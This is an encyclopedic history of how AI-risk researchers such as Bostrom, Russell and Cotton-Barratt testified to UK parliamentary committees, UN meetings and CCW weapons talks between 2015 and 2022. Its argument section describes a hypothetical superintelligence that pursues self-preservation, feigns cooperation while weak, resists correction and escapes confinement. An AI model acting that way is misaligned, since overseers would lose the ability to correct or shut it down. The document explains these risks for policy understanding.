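# Expert testimony on advanced AI risk before legislatures and government commissions, 2015–2022

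## The witnesses, their argument and the kinds of official hearing

Between 2015 and 2022, a small group of researchers and technology executives told parliaments, congressional committees, government commissions and United Nations meetings that very capable AI might escape human control. Most testimony on AI in those years dealt with near-term concerns, such as biased decisions and lost jobs. This group worried about superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every domain, and about misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. They thought the two together could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's prospects.

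Two academics supplied most of the reasoning behind the testimony. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the standard AI textbook, so officials could not easily dismiss him as an outsider. Some of the better-known witnesses came to the subject through reading. Elon Musk, who warned US state governors about AI in 2017, had publicly recommended Bostrom's book.

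### The argument

Bostrom starts from the observation that humans run the planet, and gorillas do not, because of fairly small differences between the two kinds of brain. Machines that surpassed people in general intelligence would hold the same sort of advantage over people. He sees no reason to treat the human brain as a ceiling: engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, and can do little of this to a brain. On timing he was vague on purpose. When an interviewer asked how long we had, Bostrom (2014), in *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, replied that nobody knows. He cited a survey of AI experts whose median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century. (Many researchers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI.)

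The step from human level to superintelligence might then be short. Bostrom's model of it is a fraction, as Brundage explained in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), a review of the book:

rate of improvement = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. At first, human developers supply the effort. After a "crossover point", the system does most of the work of improving itself, so the effort grows with its intelligence. If effort is proportional to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. The first project to reach that point might get so far ahead that no rival could restrain it.

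Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning whatever a system pursues for its own sake. This orthogonality thesis counters the common hope that a very clever machine would also be wise. Bostrom defines intelligence narrowly, as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a superintelligence could care about nothing except calculating the decimals of pi. He allows some exceptions: a very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He grants that a fully rational being might grasp moral truths and be moved by them, as some philosophers object, but says a system could be superb at planning and still lack whatever faculty that requires. The thesis is about which minds are possible, not how easy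 it would be to give a machine the goal you want. Bostrom thinks a simple goal like calculating pi is probably easier to build in than human values.

A companion claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, holds that some intermediate aims are useful for nearly any final goal, so a capable system will probably pursue them whatever its makers intended. This could make even a harmless-sounding goal, such as calculating pi, dangerous. Bostrom lists five such aims: self-preservation, keeping the final goal unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A system can do more for its goal if nobody switches it off, and a future version with a different goal would not finish the job. The other three aims help with almost everything. Modest goals offer limited protection. A system that only had to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it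 had made 32, if nothing else it could do served the goal better. Bostrom adds that a system with strong rivals, or without easy ways of getting more resources, may not benefit from expanding.

Russell reached much the same conclusion with a shorter argument. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) was a comment on *The Myth Of AI*, an essay by the technologist Jaron Lanier. In the passage that AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* quotes, Russell was concerned about a machine that makes very good decisions in the service of a slightly wrong objective. He dismissed talk of "spooky emergent consciousness". In his mathematical version of the argument, *n* variables describe the world and the objective mentions only *k* of them. An optimizer will often push the remaining variables to extreme values if that improves its score even a little. If one of those variables is something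 people care about, such as breathable air, the solution that scores best may be terrible for people. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Brundage repeats a grimmer illustration from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which an AI told to keep people safe and happy might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips".

The last step in Bostrom's argument is that people might not get the chance to fix a superintelligence's bad objectives, as they routinely do with ordinary software. A system with a reason to protect itself and its goal also has a reason to resist correction, and if it is much better at planning than its operators, it will probably succeed. Good behaviour beforehand proves little, because cooperating with people may be the best way for the system to serve its goal while it is weak. Once it can do better without them, Bostrom writes,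 "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn". He therefore puts little faith in confinement. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, an outline that ties each premise to its chapter, summarises his conclusion that a superintelligence would find ways around limits on what it can do, so safety has to come from the values its designers give it. The research problem of giving it those values is called value alignment. The Oxford Martin School (2014) put the hopeful side of this in its announcement of the book, saying that humans "get to make the first move".

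Alan Turing had said something similar in 1951. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* quotes his remark that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Bostrom and Russell gave reasons why a machine without malice might do so.

Early critics mostly disputed how fast AI would advance. Brundage, who was then at Arizona State University and later worked for both Bostrom's institute and OpenAI, collected three of their objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that "intelligence" is just a name for having many good mental tools, so there is no single place to improve it and no plausible way for one project to outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasts, looked for evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance faster, and found surprisingly little. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, suspected that AI might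 hit a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity, though he has since become one of the most prominent people warning of the danger. If the critics were right, people would have time to notice a badly chosen goal and change it, and the claim about irreversibility would be much weaker. This is less of a problem for Russell's version of the argument, which depends on a system being capable enough to resist interference and less on how long it took to get there.

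Eric Drexler, who worked alongside Bostrom, questioned the picture of advanced AI as a single agent with a goal. In a 2019 report he argued that many jobs don't need such an agent, and that an economy of specialised AI services could deliver most of the benefits with less risk, as Sandberg recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024).

The book also gave witnesses few specific policies to recommend to a legislature. Brundage admired it but found that it offered "little in the way of concrete suggestions" for society at large. Bostrom proposed slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, but said little about which technologies or how to slow them. He also proposed that superintelligence should serve all of humanity. A minister could agree with both proposals and still have no specific action to take.

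### The organisations

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. The technology writer James Martin provided its first funding, and from 2017 its main funder was the American foundation Open Philanthropy, which made grants of £1.6 million and £13.3 million. FHI had about 40 staff at its peak. Sandberg, who worked there, wrote a history of the institute that he says "will not be unbiased". In it, he names eight staff who spoke to the UK Parliament. He blames FHI's closure on Oxford's philosophy faculty, which froze its hiring and fundraising in 2020 and let the remaining contracts lapse. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

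The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012. Tallinn provided seed money, and according to the Oxford Martin School he has put millions into research on controlling AI. Cambridge's other centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, opened in 2016 with £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. It studies AI in both the present and the long term. The university brought both centres into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity in 2023.

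The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the oldest of the American groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, started it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute, and private donors, including Tallinn and the investor Peter Thiel, have funded it. It made public communication and policy its priorities in 2024, and the next year Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Max Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014 with Tallinn and three others. Musk gave $10 million in 2015 for FLI's safety research grants, of which $1.5 million went to a centre under Bostrom. FLI later turned to campaigning and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

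OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with Musk and Sam Altman as its first co-chairs and $1 billion in pledges from them and other backers. It said it would build AGI for everyone's benefit. Musk left the board in 2018. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took $1 billion from Microsoft, and it is now one of the leading AI companies. Its witnesses therefore had an interest that the academics lacked, because their employer was trying to build the technology they were warning officials about.

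These organisations overlapped. Tallinn was involved in CSER, FLI and MIRI, Musk's money reached FLI, FHI and OpenAI, and FHI was a partner in the Leverhulme Centre. Officials who heard from several of them were often hearing from one network of friends, colleagues and donors. Four submissions from such a network are weaker evidence of expert agreement than four from strangers, though that does not make the argument wrong.

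### The kinds of official hearing

"Testified before the government" can mean very different things, and the differences matter for judging how much anyone in power had to engage.

| Setting | Who invites | Who sets the questions | Must anyone reply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK select committee | Anyone may write in; the committee picks whom to hear in person | The committee | By convention, the government answers the committee's report, normally within two months |
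| US congressional hearing | The committee's majority, with some places for the minority's choices | The chair picks the subject; members ask what they like | No |
| Public consultation | A department or agency invites everyone | The department or agency | It depends on the country and the type of consultation |
| UN side event | The state or agency that hosts it | The host | No |

A select committee is a group of members of either House of Parliament that holds an inquiry and reports. An inquiry typically begins with a request for written evidence, such as the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *Call for evidence* (2017). The committee published eleven questions, asked for answers of no more than six sides of A4, and reserved the right to decide what to accept as written evidence. It then invited some people to give oral evidence, which means answering members'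 questions in a formal session, usually in public. Researchers can therefore submit written evidence without an invitation, and are sometimes then asked to testify. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), from a session that May, lists a joint paper by FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project (an offshoot of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism) among the witnesses' written evidence.

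The committee's questions still influence what people say. In 2017, the committee asked about the next 5, 10 and 20 years, jobs, data monopolies and "pragmatic solutions". The closest it came to inviting Bostrom's argument was the word "safety", in a note under the question on ethics.

An invitation matters more in Congress. Witnesses file a written statement, read out a short version and then take questions from each member, usually for five minutes each. Members may send further questions afterwards, which the witness has to answer. The committee need not write a report, and the administration need not respond to the testimony. A hearing can lead to a bill, but many produce no further action.

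Consultations are the easiest kind of official hearing to take part in, but governments can also ignore the submissions most easily. UK departments normally publish a response that summarises what they received. A US agency that proposes a binding rule must address significant comments on it, but one that only issues a "request for information" does not have to respond. The 2015 talks at the UN were side events, which run alongside the formal proceedings and cannot make decisions. One country's mission can book the room and choose the panel for a side event, and a speaker can still truthfully claim to have addressed diplomats at the UN.

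### Bostrom before the Lords, July 2014

Bostrom first appeared at a hearing of this kind on 22 July 2014, less than three weeks after his book came out in Britain and before there was any official inquiry into AI. He gave evidence to a Lords committee on digital skills, alongside a manager from a supercomputing centre and a director of the government's innovation agency. The committee's notice for the session, UK Parliament's *Is the UK ready for the technologies of the future?* (2014), listed likely questions on big data, skills shortages and inequality, but none on the dangers of AI.

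The subject came up anyway, because the sociologist Lord Giddens had heard of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The House of Lords' *Revised transcript of evidence taken before The Select Committee on Digital Skills* (2014) records him asking Bostrom to "quickly say a bit" about it. Bostrom gave the comparison with gorillas and said there was a fair probability that machines would surpass humans by mid-century, or at least by the end of the century. He said this would be the most important event in human history, "with enormous dangers", and that people would need to set up the initial conditions so as to survive it. He urged everybody to buy the book for more detail. He did not present the two theses about goals, so he never explained to the peers why superintelligence would be dangerous.

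When Lord Giddens asked whether computers would destroy jobs, Bostrom's reply included the one remark that questioned the inquiry's aim of helping Britain go digital faster. He said that for humanity's very long-term prospects it was "not at all clear" that faster progress in computing was desirable, since more time to prepare for superintelligence might be better. He called this "a bigger discussion", but no member followed it up, and the next witness talked about driverless cars. Bostrom was blunter with journalists. In Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he said that a sane and coordinated humanity would "postpone development of superintelligence until we figure out how to do so safely".

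At the end, a member asked each witness for one change politicians could make to improve Britain's digital competitiveness. Bostrom suggested that the country recruit talented young people from abroad, the way a company hires, with a possible path to citizenship for those who started businesses. The chair called this "a controversial note on which to end".

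## Briefings and advice at the United Nations, 2015–2021

Bostrom next addressed officials on 7 October 2015, when he and Max Tegmark of FLI briefed diplomats at UN headquarters in New York. This time AI was on the programme from the start. The event was more modest than some of the coverage suggested.

### The New York side event, October 2015

Georgia's mission to the UN organised the meeting with the United Nations Interregional Crime and Justice Research Institute (UNICRI). The meeting was mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. Georgia was the first country to adopt a national CBRN plan with UNICRI's help, and wanted to help other governments do the same, according to UNICRI's *CBRN National Action Plans* (2015). AI came late in the programme. Tegmark (2015) notes in *AI safety at the United Nations* that his talk begins almost two hours into the video,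 and Bostrom's 20 minutes after that.

UNICRI included AI because it thought terrorists might use autonomous machines to deliver CBRN materials. Its director, Cindy Smith, spoke of a duty to prevent "the deliberate misuse of new breakthroughs". Bostrom worried instead that a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would be dangerous even if everyone who used it meant well.

Gizmodo published the fullest account of Bostrom's remarks. He told the delegates that all the really big existential risks come from human activity. People have survived earthquakes, plagues and asteroid strikes, he said, but this century they will introduce things that nobody has faced before. He called the control problem the most critical difficulty with superintelligence. He said the solutions that "immediately spring to people's minds" fail, and that people will need one that works before they build the system.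 He recommended a new research field that would attract top mathematicians and computer scientists and collaborate closely with AI developers. He also wanted every long-range AI project to commit to the common good of humanity. He told the delegates much more than the peers had heard in 2014, but he proposed nothing that diplomats could negotiate.

Gizmodo reported little of Tegmark's talk beyond his view, shared with Bostrom, that AI could do a great deal of good but could also get out of control. He had argued this in print the year before, in an article with Russell and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, while its long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all.

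The meeting was a side event, not a hearing, and the 130 people who attended, from more than 65 countries, had no power to adopt anything. UNICRI and the Future of Humanity Institute both date it to 7 October 2015, and Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom sets out threats from future technologies at UN meeting* (2015), published on 12 October, places it "last week". Gizmodo's incorrect date of 14 October may come from Tegmark's post about the event, which FLI published that day. SwissCognitive's *Experts Warn UN Panel About the Dangers of Artificial Superintelligence* (2017) repeated the incorrect date, and its headline refers to a UN panel that did not exist.

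UNICRI continued its work on AI that November, when it briefed delegates to the Chemical Weapons Convention in The Hague on autonomous systems. *Artificial Intelligence and Robotics at the United Nations* (Beridze, 2016), a set of slides by a UNICRI adviser, also lists a training course for journalists and a second General Assembly event in October 2016, with a speaker from the quantum computing company 1QBit. One slide, titled "An Existential Risk?", comes right after slides about drones near nuclear plants and on the Japanese prime minister's roof.

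In September 2017 UNICRI signed an agreement with the Netherlands to open a Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in The Hague. UNICRI (2017) traces the centre to a programme that it began in 2014, though elsewhere UNICRI gives early 2015. Both dates are before the October 2015 briefing, so they don't support crediting Bostrom and Tegmark with the centre. However, Irakli Beridze, who made the slides and now heads the centre, told Global Initiative (2018) that UNICRI's work to raise awareness of AI at the UN began with the 2015 event.

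The centre later specialised in its hosts' concerns. It held a meeting with INTERPOL on AI in law enforcement. At the centre's fifth anniversary, UNICRI (2022) described the centre's work as helping people understand how AI can serve justice and security, and how malicious actors may misuse it.

### Russell in Geneva

Six months before the New York event, Russell had addressed a meeting with more official standing. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty that bans or restricts weapons with excessively cruel or indiscriminate effects. Its members met on 13–17 April 2015 to discuss lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, this was an "informal" meeting of experts, and the chair would report on it under his own responsibility. But the states had convened it themselves,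 and 90 countries attended. Russell was one of 30 invited speakers.

Russell (2022) recalls that Human Rights Watch sent him a puzzling email in February 2013, asking him to support a ban on "killer robots". He replied that they might start with a code of conduct for computer scientists that prohibits designing algorithms that can decide to kill people. Two years later the CCW asked him to explain what "autonomy" meant, whether anyone could build such weapons, and what the arguments were for and against them.

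Russell thought autonomy was relatively simple. A programmer writes a chess program but does not choose its moves. The program soon reaches positions nobody has seen before and chooses which pieces to take itself. An autonomous weapon would choose its targets in the same sense, using images from its camera, without needing to be conscious or malicious.

He disagreed with his allies about how soon such weapons could be built. Campaigners were saying 20 to 30 years, while his robotics colleagues told him "18 months, tops". The components already existed: small quadcopters, self-driving car software that tracked people and vehicles, and explosives light enough to carry. The weapons could also be less reliable than self-driving cars. An army would accept a weapon that worked 80% of the time because it could send three instead of one.

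Russell appealed to governments' self-interest because he did not expect moral arguments alone to persuade the ones that mattered. A weapon with no human on board can be very small. He described a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, with three grams of explosive, that could kill a person at close range. A shipping container might hold a million of them, and because none would need a human supervisor, someone could launch them all at once. He thought autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction and that this would be a disaster for international security.

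Russell also came to think that campaigners had made a strategic mistake by concentrating on robots that hit civilians by accident. The American and British delegations answered that better targeting would save civilian lives. Russell replied that this assumes armies would use the new weapons much as they use drones. If more groups used them, more often and for other purposes, civilian deaths could rise even though each weapon was more accurate.

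Russell mentioned the argument about uncontrollable AI only briefly in his talk. An account in The New Atlantis (2015), by a delegate from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, which supports a ban, quotes him asking where the arms race would end, and whether people should begin by arming AI "given long-term concerns" about its controllability. The delegate also wrote that China's opening statement cited warnings by Russell and Hawking about out-of-control "superintelligent" AI. If so, a major power raised the subject at a treaty meeting months before Bostrom and Tegmark spoke in New York. The evidence is thin, however. The delegate missed most of the opening statements, and UNODA's page for the meeting has no text of China's. The campaign's own account, Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, says China was concerned about "cold-blooded killing" and the strategic balance,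 and does not mention superintelligence.

The questions that followed were mostly about weapons. Canada asked about deterrence, and Sierra Leone asked how to keep a human involved. The next day Ireland asked whether a weapon that learns could have unintended consequences, which was closer to Russell's wider concern. Russell found himself popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans and British, who he suspects wanted to keep their military lead. Paul Scharre, who had helped write US policy on these weapons, spoke in the same session and argued for agreed "rules of the road" instead of a ban.

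Russell concluded that slide presentations were not enough. In July 2015 he and others launched an open letter calling for a ban, which 4,667 AI researchers signed. He then worked with filmmakers on *Slaughterbots*, a seven-minute drama that FLI paid for. In it, an arms manufacturer's chief executive demonstrates a tiny killer drone, and unknown attackers later use swarms of the drones against members of the US Congress and students. The film had millions of views online.

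Russell presented the video in Geneva on 13 November 2017, the first day of a new round of CCW talks. *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017) and the UN's timetable confirm that he showed it at a lunchtime side event hosted by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, though the showing is sometimes described as a UN screening. Russell remembers Russia's ambassador asking angrily why they were discussing "science fiction" that could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. The chair of the talks, Amandeep Gill of India, was calmer, announcing that "the robots are not taking over the world", according to Digital Trends.

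Russell's argument about timing was the stronger one. A Turkish company had unveiled an armed quadcopter, the Kargu, earlier that year. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Kargus "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. He reads this as autonomous use, though the phrase "remotely engaged" leaves some doubt.

### Why weapons got a formal process

The 2017 talks were more formal than the earlier ones because the CCW's members had decided in December 2016 to replace the informal meetings with a Group of Governmental Experts, the format they had used to negotiate earlier protocols. No UN body took a similar step on superintelligence in these years.

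The weapons campaigners' biggest advantage was having a forum for their case. The CCW's members met every year and could add a protocol on a new kind of weapon, as they did in 1995 when they pre-emptively banned blinding lasers. No treaty body was responsible for the goals of a civilian computer program. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute was still asking the UN, in its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact*, for a place where every country could discuss any question about AI. It pointed out that the weapons talks excluded 67 UN members that had not joined the CCW, and could not deal with non-military uses or arms races.

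Foreign ministry lawyers could also assess the weapons under existing law. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, so the lawyers could start work on whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier. But an AI that resisted its operators' corrections would not obviously break any rule the lawyers dealt with.

The weapons campaign also had more advocates than superintelligence, which had two speakers and a sympathetic host in New York. The campaign began in 2013, and 44 states had spoken on the subject by the end of that year. Fifty campaigners came to the April 2015 meeting, from groups including Human Rights Watch and Article 36, a British organisation that later gave evidence to MPs. They asked for a ban on developing, producing and using one class of weapon, which is a kind of measure diplomats know how to draft.

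The remoteness of superintelligence can't fully explain why diplomats didn't take it up. They continued their talks on autonomous weapons even though several governments described those as remote too. Britain told the 2015 meeting that such weapons "do not exist and may never exist".

Formal talks have not produced a treaty, however. The group works by consensus, so a few states can block an agreement. Unpaid contributions, mostly Brazil's, led to the cancellation of its first scheduled meeting, according to *Report on Activities* (Wareham, 2018). When the group met in November 2017, the number of states in favour of a ban rose to 22. DeepMind's Sean Legassick told the meeting that his company also supported a ban. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed any political or legal commitment. A round of talks in 2021 also failed. In September 2026, ministers and UN officials at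 a forum in New York were still calling on states to begin negotiating, according to FLI's website.

### Advice to the Secretary-General and the Human Development Report

Experts could also advise UN officials. In July 2018 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, convened a 20-member High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by the philanthropist Melinda Gates and the businessman Jack Ma. It dealt with digital technology in general and reported in June 2019.

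FLI's documented role came in the follow-up, the Secretary-General's 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. The UN invited FLI to help lead the Roadmap's work on AI alongside the governments of Finland and France, UNESCO and two UN offices. According to Future of Life Institute's *Global AI governance at the UN*, they recommended an advisory body that would help countries develop and use AI, give more of them a voice in global discussions, and apply AI to the UN's development goals. FLI worked to reduce extreme risks, yet it endorsed a proposal that did not explicitly mention losing control of AI, perhaps because it was working with governments and agencies that had other priorities. The proposal eventually led to the UN AI Advisory Body, which Guterres set up in October 2023, almost a year after the release of ChatGPT. The body's *Governing AI for Humanity* traces the body's origin to the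 Roadmap.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) who also gave evidence to a Lords inquiry into extreme risks, wrote directly about existential risk and how to protect humanity's long-term potential. His seven-page piece appeared in the UN Development Programme (UNDP)'s *Human Development Report* of December 2020. Ord told FHI that the UN already did a lot about individual risks, such as nuclear war, but less about existential risk as a whole. Because the piece was a signed contribution, no government had to respond to it. UNDP invited him back, and *What kind of institution is needed for existential security?* (Ord, 2022) contributed to the 2021/2022 edition.

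Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his plan for the UN's future, in September 2021, between Ord's two pieces. It proposed a Global Digital Compact, and the UN's follow-up policy brief, *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), names AI governance as an area where cooperation is urgent. The proposal continues the work on digital cooperation that FLI had joined, but many governments and organisations contributed to that work, so FLI's influence is hard to isolate. The case for Ord's influence is weaker. The plan shares his interest in future generations and large global risks, but many other people were pressing the UN on both, so the overlap does not show that anyone took the ideas from his seven pages.

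## The House of Commons robotics inquiry of 2016

The Commons Science and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into robotics and AI in March 2016. Its witnesses included Owen Cotton-Barratt, a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The government normally responds to select committees, whereas nobody was required to respond to Bostrom and Tegmark in New York.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee launched the inquiry because the government could not produce a short statement the committee had requested of the evidence behind its AI policy, according to the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016). The MPs asked for evidence on jobs and skills, economic opportunities, research funding, and "social, legal and ethical issues". Only the last of these left much room for Bostrom's argument. They received 67 written submissions, at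 least five of them from FHI and its allies, and heard 12 witnesses in person, of whom only Cotton-Barratt came from those groups.

### What the researchers asked for

Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), wrote in a personal capacity and only about the long term. His *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* begins with I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing during the war. In 1965 Good tried to estimate the economic value of an "ultra-intelligent machine". He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, which he called a "mega-Keynes". But he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect could be hugely good or hugely bad.

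Since 1965, Price thought, it had become obvious why people would build such a machine. Nobody knew how long the path was, but each step along it would be worth a lot of money, so companies and governments would follow it by default. On timing, he quoted an AI researcher who had tried to calm the public by saying that human-level AI was still "decades away", and added the word "only" before the phrase.

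He asked for a standing body rather than a law, because he thought a single decisive intervention was impractical when the timetable depended on discoveries nobody had made yet. Technologists, academics and officials would sit on the body, under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, and monitor AI for the foreseeable future. He wanted its remit to be explicitly long-term from the start, because otherwise short-term concerns would always displace long-term ones. His colleague Simon Beard sent a companion submission on how uncertain any estimate of the risks must be.

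In joint evidence, FHI, CSER, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project told the committee that Britain could make the best use of its expertise through a "Warnock-Style" commission. The campaign group Future Advocacy made the same suggestion. The philosopher Mary Warnock had chaired a government inquiry into IVF and embryo research in the early 1980s, and its recommendations led to a law and a regulator. According to the Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed FHI, the institute also asked the government to take a "broad and global view" of AI, and asked both industry and government to create regulatory bodies to make sure that development was safe.

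People who worry about AI still cite the Warnock example. In a Lords debate on superintelligent AI in January 2026, a peer repeated a colleague's point about it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Warnock proposed that scientists should not experiment on human embryos beyond 14 days, at a time when they could keep them alive for only two days. She had settled the moral question before the technology made it urgent. But the comparison has limits. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, so IVF itself was no longer hypothetical. Warnock's rule also worked partly because days are easy to count, whereas in 2016 there was no agreed way to measure how close an AI was to being dangerous.

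### The first panel, 24 May 2016

Nicola Blackwood, the committee's chair, opened the first session by quoting Elon Musk's line that developing AI was "summoning the demon". She added that others thought general AI was still decades away. For most of the morning, MPs and witnesses treated these as rival views, although a danger can be both enormous and decades away.

She put the question first to Nick Jennings, a computer scientist who represented the Royal Society's working group on machine learning and had recently been a government chief scientific adviser. Jennings said that narrow AI was already in everyone's phone, but that general AI of the kind in the movies was "an extremely long way away".

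Graham Stringer, a Labour MP, apologised for raising "the 'Terminator' question". He asked whether there was any danger, even in the middle distance, of AI getting out of control as it does in the film. Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre for the UK Atomic Energy Authority, said that going too far down "the sci-fi route" would distract from jobs and growth. Jennings said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". Stringer then asked whether it might happen in the more distant future. Philip Nelson, who chaired Research Councils UK, said that the future was hard to predict. When Stringer remarked that he wasn't ruling it out, Nelson replied that using and regulating the technology properly would head off such scenarios "right away".

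That answer assumed that somebody would know how to keep such a system under control. The same panel had been much less confident a few minutes earlier, when Jim Dowd, another Labour MP, asked how anyone could be sure that a system which keeps learning has learned what its makers intended. Jennings said that engineers can prove certain things about fixed software if they are willing to pay for it, but that for adaptive systems this was "an area of science that we do not really know how to do". Nelson agreed and called it a fundamental problem. The panel had therefore conceded an important part of FHI's case without saying so, and disagreed with FHI mainly about how soon the problem would matter.

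Jennings also advised MPs to regulate the uses of AI and leave its "foundational principles" alone. A driverless car and a phone that recognises speech may share some technology, but the car is far more likely to injure someone. This was good advice for the AI of 2016, when each system did one job. It would be harder to apply to a general system whose makers could not list its uses in advance.

MPs repeatedly brought up science fiction. Dowd said that *Star Trek*'s *The Wrath of Khan* had "exactly the same" premise as *The Terminator*, although the villain in *The Wrath of Khan* is a genetically engineered man, not a machine. He also asked whether engineers could build in something like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Buckingham pointed out that Asimov's stories are about how the laws fail. Nelson said that a research council workshop had replaced them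 with five new principles. Later in the session Chris Green, a Conservative, brought up *Demolition Man*, in which a machine fines people for swearing. Blackwood mentioned *Captain America: Civil War*.

The jokes were harmless, but *The Terminator* gave MPs the wrong picture of the argument. In the film, a computer becomes self-aware and turns on its makers. Bostrom and Russell argue that a highly capable machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous even without consciousness or malice. No witness explained this to the committee.

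### Cotton-Barratt's evidence

Cotton-Barratt appeared on the second panel with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns for human control over weapons. Blackwood asked them how close general-purpose AI was. Moyes said it was not his area. Cotton-Barratt said it was very hard to be confident, but that several surveys of AI researchers had given similar answers. The average expert thought human-level AI had an even chance of arriving by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. If anything, those dates now look late. He warned that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists, but said they know the technology better than outsiders do.

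In his submission, Price had cited one such survey, by Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller. Bostrom's involvement does not make the figures wrong, since the answers came from AI researchers, but MPs might have wanted to know that the head of the witness's institute had helped collect some of the evidence.

The dates are hard to reconcile with what Jennings had said about an hour earlier. If human-level AI has an even chance of arriving by 2050, many people in the room could expect to live to see it. Nobody pointed this out, and Cotton-Barratt, who twice said he agreed with the previous panel, did not press the disagreement. By the end, Blackwood said both panels had given her the same clear message that the technology was at an early stage and nobody knew where it was going.

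Asked what legislators should do now, Cotton-Barratt told them not to attempt an answer to the long-term questions:

- It was too early for a definitive answer, and "as legislators you should not be trying to create one".
- The rules they wrote for the next few years should still make sense if the systems became radically more capable, because arrangements tend to stick once people have set them up.
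- Good early rules might also give other countries something to follow.

This advice is modest and fairly sensible, but it is hard to act on because a minister would have to guess what the more capable systems will be like. He offered two possible examples. A machine could decide small matters alone, but it should "meaningfully consult a human" on important plans. The decision to kill might also be a natural place to draw a line, even if letting machines make it looked beneficial in the short term, though he said he wasn't sure about this second example.

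Stringer asked how anyone could check that a learning system was doing what its designers had intended. Cotton-Barratt said that there should be more research on this. He said that people understood how a Go program learned, but not how it chose its moves. He divided transparency into the questions of who can understand the system (its programmers, its users or the public) and in how much detail. Stringer then asked whether opacity would limit the use of AI in surgery. "It could," said Cotton-Barratt. When Stringer called that a political answer, Cotton-Barratt added that patients might accept an opaque system if the statistics showed that it was safer, but that they would be giving something up, and "we should perhaps be unhappy" about that.

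He made his most distinctive argument when Blackwood asked whether it was too early for this research. He said it would be for most technologies, because safety research gets easier as a technology gets closer and researchers can take apart things that exist. He thought AI was an exception only because its effects might be so extreme that it was worth designing ahead. His argument depends heavily on that claim about stakes. Someone who shared Jennings's view of the timing could reasonably reply that research done decades early would study the wrong machines.

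Chris Green, an MP, brought up "value alignment" and asked how anyone would align a system with our moral codes. Cotton-Barratt said that many of the people concerned about the long term worked on this problem. He said systems might become too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they did, and their actions would still need to serve human interests. He added that researchers were still only drawing up agendas.

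He never used the word "superintelligence", mentioned extinction, or explained why a capable system might resist correction, the step that makes Bostrom's argument alarming. He came closest to that argument in his last answer, to a question about preparing the public. He said that making machines act in line with human interests might be easy or hard, and that reasonable people disagreed about which, but that the government shouldn't just assume it was easy. He asked the government to support research, in universities or in its own departments.

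Cotton-Barratt also passed up a chance to argue for his institute's main proposal, a Warnock-style commission. Matt Warman, a Conservative MP, noted that the government planned to set up a council on data science ethics, and asked whether AI needed one too. Cotton-Barratt thought that the data council was probably enough for now, and that MPs could revisit the question in a few years if AI became more sophisticated. He may have seen an ethics council as different from the commission, but he did not mention the commission.

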